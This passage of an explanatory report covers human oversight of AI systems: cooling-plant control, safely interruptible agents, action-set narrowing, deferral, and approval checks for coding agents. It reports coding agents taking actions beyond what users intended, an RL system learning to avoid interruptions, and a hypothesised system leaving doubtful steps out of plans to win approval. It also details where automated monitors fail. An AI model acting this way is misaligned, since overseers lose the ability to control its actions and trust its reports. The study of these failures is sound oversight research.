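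Writing the limits was hard because facility managers, who could easily recognise a problem when they saw one, had never had to list every possible problem in advance. Some of their limits conflicted and left the system with no permitted action. Engineers relaxed other limits after noticing that the old controller was doing things the new system was forbidden to do. People still made judgements about the plant, but they made them occasionally, about rules, instead of every five minutes, about actions.

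The system could guarantee that it met the 59 limits on its own settings, but it could only predict whether the 24 readings would stay within theirs. It kept the readings within their limits about as often as the old controller did.

The old records caused a different problem because the old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings rarely varied. The networks learned to ignore the settings and predict from other factors, such as the weather and the building's load. Their predictions were accurate but useless for choosing an action. The engineers wrote tests based on what they knew about cooling (for instance, running two chillers when one would do wastes energy) and used the results to decide which networks to deploy. They also ended up training only on data from periods when the new system was in charge, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. Direct control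 has an advantage here, because operators who rejected most of the unusual recommendations would have produced records nearly as uninformative as the old controller's.

### How the building system did

Luo and colleagues let the new system and the old controller run each plant on alternate days for three months. They ignored the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The new system used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The engineers had tuned the old controllers beforehand, so the savings might be larger in an ordinary building. The savings were smallest in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the equipment was running near full capacity and the system had little left to optimise.

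This is a much fairer test of what the learned system added than a comparison with past performance. But because the old controller was also automatic, the test doesn't measure how requiring an operator's approval would have changed the results.

One strategy the system used suggests that requiring an operator's approval might have made it less effective. The sensor in one chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The system set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at exactly 45°F in the main pipe. An operator who remembered the 45°F limit could easily have rejected the 47°F setting. The filter allowed it because it checked the predicted temperature in the main pipe, where the limit applied.

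People kept control over whether the system ran. Each building used its old controller until an operator flipped a switch. The old controller took over again automatically if the system broke a limit by more than the tolerance or found no permitted action. DeepMind's team and Trane could each turn the system off if they were uncomfortable with its choices, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

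### Is this reinforcement learning?

The building system uses reinforcement learning, according to its developers. It is less certain that Google's data-centre system does, because Gamble and Gao never use the term and describe networks that predict the effects of actions and a search for the best one. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) declines to count Google's system as an example unless a public first-hand source shows that it used reinforcement learning and not predictive control, in which engineers build a model of the plant and plan with it. He does count the Trane trials, as two field experiments and not a broad rollout.

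Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, come close to providing that source. They say that the core reinforcement learning algorithm in their system is similar to the one Google's data centres used, which leaves some room for doubt. The boundary between reinforcement learning and model-predictive control is blurry anyway. In *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, Lazic and Boutilier (2018) describe a different Google cooling system and call it a reinforcement learning agent.

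How far ahead a system has to look matters more than its label when deciding who should make the final call. The building system's networks looked only 15 minutes ahead, or three decisions, a much shorter sequence than three days of sepsis treatment. Its success is good evidence for direct control where the effects of an action appear quickly, but weak evidence where they take days.

### Deployments since then

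*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, 2025) reports 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre. The system learned from existing records and saved 14–21% of cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limit. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a system in a simulator because learning on live equipment could have caused unsafe temperatures or service failures. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* covers a Japanese trial, due to start in July 2026, of a system that predicts servers' thermal state and adjusts the cooling itself.

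Direct control has spread beyond Google, but good measurements of it remain scarce. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to results at other sites. It also notes that Google's 40% saving is still the industry's best-known benchmark after a decade. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres for 2025, but that figure also depends on building design and climate, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI control.

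Newer projects tend to plan the handover in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled supercomputers, proposes testing a trained system first on a small physical rig, then in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where operators log its decisions but nobody carries them out. After that, the system would control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode spares operators the work that Google's operators complained about. It shows whether the system would have done anything alarming, but not whether its decisions would have saved energy.

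### What a system learns from being interrupted

Letting people take back control raises a further problem if the system keeps learning when they do so. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching earns more reward because it is more important, but it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Suppose a completed trip outside earns 1, an interrupted trip earns nothing, and the same time spent sorting earns 0.6. The robot then averages only 0.5 outside, so it learns to stay indoors, though nobody intended this.

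Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, the method that Faros and colleagues adapted, values the next step by the best action available. A similar rule, Sarsa, uses the action actually carried out. If an operator takes over, the operator's action therefore affects Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's.

An example from Orseau and Armstrong's proof can be adapted to cooling. An efficient way of running the plant earns a reward of 1 at every step, and a cautious way earns 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.5, the efficient way is worth 2 in total and the cautious way 1.8. Suppose operators never interrupt the cautious way, but half the time they take over at the second step of the efficient one, and that step then earns nothing. The efficient way is now worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. Sarsa will learn to choose the cautious way, while Q-learning will still choose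 the efficient one.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that in the long run it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa needs a small change to be safely interruptible. After an interruption, its update must use an action that the system would have chosen itself. Their proof assumes a task with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and a system that keeps trying every action. An operator who always steps in at the same point can prevent the system from doing so, so the operator must sometimes let it continue while it is learning. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every method can be made safely interruptible, including those that adjust a policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems, lists one such method, policy gradient, as not safely interruptible, though sometimes fixable.

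Ignoring interruptions can lead a system to the worse choice. If the operators in the example never change their habits, the cautious way is better, at 1.8 against 1.75, and the adherence-aware method of Faros and colleagues would choose it. Which approach is right depends on why people intervene. If they are nervous about a new system and will soon relax, the system should learn as if they weren't there. If they will always intervene, it should plan around them, though it may then also learn to avoid situations in which people check on it. If they intervene because the reward leaves out a real danger, neither approach will teach the system about that danger, and the engineers have to add it to the limits.

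The building system uses neither rule, but it resembles Sarsa in one respect. Its networks learn from the average power the plant actually used in the 15 minutes after each decision, so if somebody switched to the old controller during that time, the average would include power used under the old controller. The effect is probably small, because a switch can change the average for only the last three decisions before it.

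Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted periods to remedy this can also introduce a bias. The remaining records can make the system look safer without its operator than it is, especially if she is good at stepping in. If she always takes over just before a setting overheats the plant, that setting will look harmless, as the new treatment did in the records of the doctor who kept it from her allergic patients.

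### Why cooling could do without approval

Cooling has several features that intensive care lacks:

| | Cooling a building | Treating sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| When the result is known | Within minutes, for most settings | Up to 90 days later, for the AI Clinician's reward |
| Correcting a bad action | Usually possible at the next decision | The patient may already have been harmed |
| What takes over if the system stops | An automatic controller with a long record | A doctor |
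| What counts as dangerous | Mostly numerical limits, which managers can adjust | A list that labels many ordinary decisions unsafe |
| Comparing two policies | Alternate days on the same plant | A trial with many patients |

The automatic controller may be the most important of these. Before AI arrived, fixed rules chose the individual settings in cooling plants, so operators did not approve them. Operators began doing so with Google's recommendation system and stopped when direct control replaced it. A hospital that let a system set doses would be removing a judgement that doctors have always made. The stakes also differ. A poor cooling decision usually wastes electricity or makes a room uncomfortable, although an overheated data centre can take down services that many people rely on.

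Even within one cooling plant, the case for direct control is stronger for some decisions than for others. Water flow responds within about five minutes, so the learned system could set it. Chillers may switch on or off only once every two hours, so Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to decide how many should run. The order in which the chillers take turns can change only every few weeks, and the researchers left it out of the system's control.

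## A firefighting game: letting the person choose from a short list

In the cooling plants, people wrote the limits and the system chose an action within them. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) reversed these roles in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. Their system draws up a short list of permitted actions, called an action set, and a person picks one. Unlike a doctor who can ignore ordinary advice, the person can't choose an action that isn't on the list.

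The short list is meant to spare people from having to decide when they know better than the system, a judgement they often get wrong. The bail judges had to make that judgement, and most of them overrode the tool in the wrong cases. With a short list, the person chooses freely among actions that the system rates about equally, and has no say when it rates one action far above the rest.

### How the system draws up the list

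In this computer game, a forest is on fire and the player puts out one burning tile per turn. A previously trained reinforcement learning agent gives every burning tile an action value (its estimate of the total reward after putting out that tile). The system rescales these values so that the best tile scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The short list contains every tile whose score is within ε (epsilon) of the best.

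Suppose five tiles are burning:

| Tile | Score | On the list at ε = 0? | At ε = 0.1? | At ε = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.95 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.91 | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.60 | No | No | Yes |
| E | 0 | No | No | Yes |

At ε = 0 the agent is effectively playing the game, and at ε = 1 the player chooses without its help. In between, the length of the list depends on the situation. If tile B had scored 0.70 and the others less, the list at ε = 0.1 would contain only tile A. So the player gets a choice when the agent's top scores are close. If those scores are roughly right, picking the worse tile does little harm, and if they are slightly wrong, the player may pick a better tile than the one the agent scored highest.

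The rescaling has some odd effects. If three actions have action values of 10, 9 and 8, their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so at ε = 0.1 the person has no choice. Adding a fourth action worth −90 changes the scores to 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0, so the person may choose any of the original three, even though their action values are the same as before. When there are only two actions, such as giving or withholding a drug, one scores 1 and the other 0 unless they tie, so the person gets either a free choice or none.

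### Searching for the best ε

The agent's training can't reveal the right ε, because that depends on how well people play. The only way to find out is to have people play whole games at different values and compare the results. The search algorithm does this in rounds:

1. It splits the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and people play a few games at the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75.
2. It drops any interval whose average reward is too far below the best one's. The permitted gap halves with each round.
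3. It splits the remaining intervals in half and tries the new midpoints with more games. In the researchers' settings, each midpoint gets 4 games in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third.
4. When the budget of games runs out, it returns the midpoint with the highest average.

This works only if similar values of ε give similar results. Otherwise, an excellent value could be close to a poor midpoint, and the algorithm would discard it. In the table, tile C would be off the list at ε = 0.089 and on it at ε = 0.091. To smooth out such jumps, the system adds a small random amount to the score of every action except the best. Tile C's chance of making the list then rises gradually and is about 32% at ε = 0.08.

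Straitouri and colleagues prove that, with this random boost, the average total reward can't change too quickly:

difference in average reward ≤ *L* × difference in ε

But the *L* in their proof is far too large to guide a search. With a typical boost of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 1.6 million times the largest possible reward for one turn. They ran the search with *L* set to 150, so the case for the search rests on how well it performed.

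The method found the best ε on data from the experiment, and for the same number of games it got closer to the best result than a search that spread the games evenly over 100 values. But the run shown in the paper had a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people played in the whole experiment. The experiment cost £5,280, or 33p a game, so 30,000 new games would cost about £9,900. That is affordable for an online game, but a hospital could hardly treat thousands of patients at poor values of ε to find a good one.

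### What happened in 16,000 games

The researchers recruited 1,600 people online, and each played ten games on a forest of 10 by 10 tiles. Every healthy tile has between one and nine trees, and each tree adds 10 percentage points to the chance that a burning neighbour sets the tile on fire. A tile with five trees and two burning neighbours therefore has a 75% chance of catching fire in the next turn. A fire dies after three turns if the player doesn't put it out. A tile that has caught fire is lost even if the player puts the fire out, so doing so only protects the neighbouring tiles. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end, and the top 10% of players earned double pay.

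The agent had practised on 150,000 games by itself. The researchers tested about 40 values of ε, with 400 games at each. Players did best when ε was between 0.08 and 0.12. In that range, their average reward was 29.65% better than when people played alone and 2.31% better than when the agent played alone.

Each tile that catches fire adds −1 to the reward, so the percentages are presumably reductions in the number of tiles lost. If people alone lost 50 tiles per game, the agent alone would lose about 36.0 and people with the short list about 35.2. Nearly all of the improvement over unaided play comes from the agent, and in this example the players' choices would save about 0.8 more tiles per game.

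That last tile, the players' lead over the agent, was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But the researchers compared the agent with the range of ε that had done best in the same games, and choosing the best range this way tends to exaggerate its lead. The players also beat the agent at several other values of ε, though, which would be unlikely if the effect were pure luck.

Even a small gain is notable because the agent was much better at the game than the players. In the laboratory experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, a person and a system together usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better than the person. The players probably had no extra information, since the agent also received the state of the game. More likely, small errors in the agent's action values change the ranking when two tiles are nearly tied, and people sometimes notice that the second-ranked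 tile is better.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Straitouri and colleagues say that, by design, their system does at least as well on average as the person or the agent alone. The search for the best ε includes ε = 0, which is the agent alone, and ε = 1, which is the person alone, so the best value can't be worse than either.

The guarantee does not mean that an intermediate value of ε will be better than both extremes. In another task the best ε might be 0, which would give the person only one option at each step and therefore no influence on the decisions.

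The guarantee also applies only on average. A player who is better than the agent would do best with a free choice, but she gets the same short lists as everyone else. The guarantee assumes that the search has found the true best value of ε and that people keep playing as they did during the search. If years of using short lists reduced their skill, the value chosen at the start could end up giving them too much choice.

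The researchers used one ε for every situation. People might be good at judging the start of a fire but poor at judging the end. A separate ε for each stage would then do better, but the search would need many more games. The method also needs a countable set of actions, so a drug dose would have to be divided into ranges, as in the AI Clinician.

The most serious limitation is that the person can never choose an action outside the list. Take again the 100 patients of whom ten have an unrecorded allergy. The system rates the new treatment above the usual one. With only two options, the scores are 1 and 0, so at any ε well below 1 the list contains only the new treatment. The doctor has to give it to everybody, including the ten whom she knows it will harm:

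| Arrangement | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The doctor alone, who gives everyone the usual treatment | 0.50 |
| A list with only the new treatment on it | 0.70 |
| Advice that the doctor overrides for the ten with the allergy | 0.95 |

The search would choose the short list, because 0.70 is better than 0.50, and the guarantee would hold. But the guarantee compares the list only with the person alone and the system alone, not with ordinary advice, which is much better here because this doctor overrides it in the right cases. If a doctor overrode it for ten patients at random, advice would earn 0.68, slightly less than the list. A short list is therefore most attractive where people have little private information or use it badly. That is true of the firefighting game and may be true of bail decisions, but it often won't be true of a hospital ward.

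A designer could let people choose an option outside the list with a second person's approval, much as the Allegheny call screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decline a "mandatory" investigation. That would save the patients with the allergy, but somebody would again have to judge when the system is wrong, which the list was meant to avoid.

There is little evidence beyond this one game, which the researchers call a toy. They add that a version for high-stakes work would have to account for safety and fairness as well as average reward.

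### Deferral: dividing up the cases

A short list still requires a person to act at every step. Deferral asks less of her. The system decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person, who has the final call on those. For a single decision, the system should pass a case on when

person's expected loss + cost of asking < system's expected loss

Suppose a wrong decision means a loss of 100, and asking the person adds a loss of 5. If the system has a 20% chance of being wrong about a case and the person has a 12% chance, the expected loss is 20 if the system decides and 17 if she does, so the system should pass the case on. If the system's chance of error were 15%, its expected loss would be only 15, and it should decide the case itself even though the person is still more likely to be right.

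The person's 12% is the hard number to estimate. It has to be her chance of error on cases like this one, because an average over all her work would not show which cases to send her. In the court studies, researchers could barely estimate even how good each judge was overall.

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, study a car that can pass control back and forth between a driver and a machine over a sequence of decisions. At each step, they add up the cost of the action's results, the cost of having the driver or the machine in control, and the cost of any switch. They count switches because taking over or giving up control demands mental effort from the driver.

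An invented example shows why the simple rule then fails. A trip has three stretches of road, with these expected losses:

| | Stretch 1 | Stretch 2 | Stretch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Person drives | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The machine starts in control, and each switch costs 1.5. On the second stretch, the simple rule gives control to the person, because 2 + 1.5 is less than 4. On the third, it returns control to the machine, because 1 + 1.5 is less than 3. The trip costs 1 + 3.5 + 2.5 = 7. If the machine had kept control throughout, the trip would have cost 6. Switching was sensible for the second stretch alone, but the rule didn't account for the cost of switching back on the third.

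A system for sequential tasks therefore has to compare costs through to the end of the trip. This requires estimating how this particular person drives, since drivers vary a great deal. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns this as it runs, starting from optimistic assumptions about both the driver and the road. It keeps the two sets of estimates separate, so what it learns about roads with one driver is useful with the next. The researchers prove that its average extra cost per step, compared with the best possible switching rule, shrinks towards zero.

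Earlier work assumed, for simplicity, that people drive the same way whether or not they have just taken over. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption. They also train the machine to complement the driver, whereas earlier work used a machine trained to drive alone. The machine first learns from records of the person driving unaided, then practises with the person so it can adapt to any changes that switching causes in their driving.

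The tests used a simulated three-lane road, with penalties of 2 for hitting grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for getting dangerously close to a car. In one test, the simulated driver couldn't recognise cars and the machine couldn't recognise grass. The machine drove about 45% of the time, and the two together did better than either alone.

In another test, the machine recognised everything, but the researchers penalised it 1 point for every step in which it had control, to represent a driver who wants to keep driving. It then drove about 25% of the time, mainly to avoid danger. The penalty is a neat way to put a value on leaving decisions to people, but somebody has to choose its size. With a penalty of 1, the machine should let the driver run over some grass, while with a penalty of 20 it would seldom step in even to avoid a car.

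In the last test, the driver briefly failed to notice cars when taking over. A comparison system with a fixed driving policy reached a stone it couldn't recognise and handed control to the driver, who steered towards a car. The system that had trained with the driver kept control. Real drivers may well be least alert just after a handover, so a rule that gives them control in the hardest moments could do so before they are ready.

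All of these drivers were simulated, and the last test used 200,000 practice trips, more than any real driver could supply. The results therefore show what the method can do with ample practice, but not yet how it would work with people.

### Adaptive support: choosing how to help

A group at Harvard left every decision to the person and used reinforcement learning to choose what kind of help to give. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments, and Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, announced the journal version in 2026. The idea resembles the Flappy Bird system that gave advice only when it mattered, but these experiments used real people.

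Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises. Daniel, for instance, is a cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight, and the options are pilates, tai chi and yoga, or running, dancing and rope skipping. A simulated AI gave the right answer about three times out of four. The learned policy could offer four kinds of help:

- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation ("pilates supports flexibility goals")
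- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed both

The policy chose between them based on the topic of the question, the participant's results so far, and whether the AI was right about this question. It also used a short questionnaire on how much the participant enjoys thinking hard, which psychologists call need for cognition. The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help and applied Q-learning to the records. They then tested the resulting policies on 316 new people, and later on another 964.

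In both experiments, participants got more answers right with the policy trained for accuracy than when they received a recommendation and explanation every time. Some of them also reached complementarity. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard were right 75% of the time with adaptive help, against 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. In the second, it was the people who enjoy it less who beat the AI, by 77% to 73%. Because the group that beat the AI changed between experiments, the advantage over the AI seems less dependable than the advantage over constant recommendations and explanations.

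A bigger problem with the comparison is that the policy had information no real system has: whether the AI's answer was correct. It mostly used this to withhold help when the AI was wrong. But each question had only two options, so a system with this information could have switched to the other option whenever the AI was wrong and been right every time. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the design isn't realistic, and say that it made the results easier to interpret. A working system would have to rely on an estimate of its own confidence, so it would sometimes withhold good advice and show bad advice.

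The results for the accuracy policy also tell us little about long sequences, because the researchers set its discount factor to 0, so only the current question counted. A second policy, designed to teach, did take future questions into account. Its reward depended on whether the participant later answered a question on the same topic correctly without help. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking less learned more with this policy than with the accuracy policy. In the second, no policy trained by reinforcement learning produced significantly more learning than the others. The researchers suspect that participants had too little practice, since they had 15 questions with help, compared with 21 in the first experiment.

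When people had to press a button to get help, those who enjoy thinking hard pressed it 52% of the time and the others only 21%. For the others, offering help on request was nearly the same as offering none.

In the second experiment, that group learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but with explanations alone they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. Both differences were only just statistically significant. If they hold up, an employer who wants staff to stay skilled enough to catch the system's mistakes may have to accept more mistakes while the staff learn.

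## Coding agents: approving each action

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer to write, test and repair software over many steps. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding them when their code passes tests. Many agents wait for a person to approve each command that could change something, so a programmer may have to make the final call dozens or hundreds of times a day.

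In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks its coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the programmer's own machine and others on a server she shares with colleagues. The agent lists the shared branches, picks out those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

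Requiring human approval seems sensible for a deletion command, because only the user knows what she meant and the deletion may be permanent. But approval works as a safeguard only if she reads the command first.

### Approval by habit

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time.

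If nearly every command is harmless, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Many of the refusals may also have little to do with danger, because programmers turn down commands and plans when they want the work done another way.

People's settings are better evidence of fatigue. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. These included 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

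*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a programmer who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever that script contains.

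### Handing approval to an automated check

Anthropic's answer is "auto mode", in which a second language model decides whether commands may run. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. By mid-November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes three routes for an action:

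1. Reading and searching files go ahead without a check.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Shell commands and most other actions go to the second model, which gives a quick yes or no. If its quick answer is to block, it reconsiders the action with more careful reasoning.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When it blocks a command, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. The system defers to the person only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. The person then starts approving actions again.

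Adding the second, slower stage means fewer safe actions are blocked, but more unwanted ones are missed. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of safe actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

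Wrongly blocking a command usually does little harm because the agent tries something else, whereas rejecting a good dose in intensive care might deprive a patient of its benefit. For coding agents, the main concern is therefore how many dangerous commands get through, and whether a person would have stopped them.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

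The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

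The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Letting either the check or a tester block a command would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If each session had 50 prompts (an invented figure), the testers would have reviewed about 52,650 prompts to make those 6 extra catches. Each extra catch would take even more reviewing in ordinary work, where dangerous commands are presumably much rarer than one per session.

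The testers caught 5% of the commands that the check missed and 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The commands that were hard for the check seem to have been hard for people too, which makes a human reviewer less useful as a backup.

The result also depends on whose decision is final when the tester and the check disagree. If the check had only advised, and the testers had decided exactly as they did in the experiment, they would have stopped only the 137 commands that both they and the check objected to and the 6 that only they caught, so the check would have added nothing. People would probably do better if they saw a warning, but the experiment didn't test that.

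Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been less careful from the start.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic was testing its own product and has an interest in users accepting auto mode. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, or might be so absorbed in her work that she reads less.

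Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether the 13.6% means that everybody catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them and the rest catch nearly none. In the second case, an employer would benefit from finding the good reviewers.

The most important missing number is how many safe commands the check wrongly blocked in the same experiment. A check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous commands. The 0.4% figure makes it unlikely that the check blocked commands indiscriminately, but it comes from a different set of actions and an earlier evaluation. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands.

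The intensive care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, but unsafe advice was common in their test and each doctor judged only six cases. Doctors and software testers differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that people are much less likely to catch a dangerous action when it is rare and comes after many harmless ones.

The independent software writer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation prompts do not produce safe behaviour. He also notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent verification of Anthropic's security claims.

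### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

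These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety system flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Then 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto-mode sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would have the lower percentage but slightly more harm. If the system flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would be much safer.

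Users also chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. A trial that assigned the mode at random, like the court trials, could settle this.

### When nobody has stated the limits

An independent test in spring 2026 had found far more misses. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The agent was allowed to cancel only the user's own jobs for that ticket, but similarly named jobs belonging to other people were next to them. It attempted 253 actions that would change something:

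| Actions | Unsafe ones allowed | Safe ones blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the check examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it did not examine | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

Part of the problem was the exemption for file edits. Some of the project's files recorded the state of jobs and stored data, so an edit could have the same effect as a command. But even among the actions it examined, the check hardly distinguished unsafe from safe. On these requests, it blocked 30% of the unsafe actions and 32% of the safe ones.

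Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be difficult, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They used a language model to judge which actions were safe. A human re-examined 50 of its judgements and agreed with 44.

The 89% figure from Anthropic's experiment can also be right. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a command to cancel a job looks routine and is wrong only if the job belongs to someone else.

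In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explained why the checks did so badly. The researchers ran the same requests on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and 132 of these broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger models didn't reliably help. With one of them, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to give a verdict and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

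The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the test environment that belonged to Alex and to a particular component. They had the checks judge the same actions again:

| Check | Out-of-scope actions allowed, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
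| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The sentence stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checks did. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. As in the cooling plants, setting limits in advance replaced much of the checking that people might otherwise have to do at each step.

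Yang and colleagues wrote these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget things, and the managers of the cooling plants also found such limits hard to write.

A user who knows which jobs are hers has information that the check lacks, so her final call could be most valuable here. But neither study measured how well people judge these requests. She would have to notice one wrong job name in a command that otherwise looks fine, perhaps after approving 50 others.

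### How oversight wears people down

People approve actions faster as a session goes on, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" over months and years too. A person using a coding agent is trying to get her own work done while checking the agent, which produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. Because most of them are fine, she takes shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. She also writes less code herself and gradually loses the skill she needs to recognise a mistake.

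In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation." The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the only cases left for the operator are the rare, difficult ones. Auto mode could have the same effect. A user may ignore the agent for hours, then have to take over after three of its actions are blocked in a row, with little idea of what it has been doing.

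Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, specific to systems that learn from people's reactions. Suppose, to use invented figures, that users approve 80% of plans that mention a doubtful step and 97% of plans that leave it out. If developers treat approval as a reward, the system will learn to leave out the doubt. The researchers present this feedback loop as a possibility, not an observation, but it follows directly from how reinforcement learning works, and it would make approvals steadily less informative.

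Their remedies include:

- **Deciding first.** The reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, as the intensive care doctors did.
- **Fewer, larger reviews.** The agent works freely within set limits, then presents related changes together.
- **Planted errors.** The employer inserts known mistakes, and a reviewer who misses them gets a break, a different task or more training.
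- **Rest and practice.** Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- **Separate roles.** The reviewer is not somebody who benefits when the work goes through, and has no output target that rewards quick approval.

Anthropic's experiment in effect planted one error per person. An employer would need to plant many more to judge any one person, since even testers early in a session missed the planted command about five times out of six. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse.

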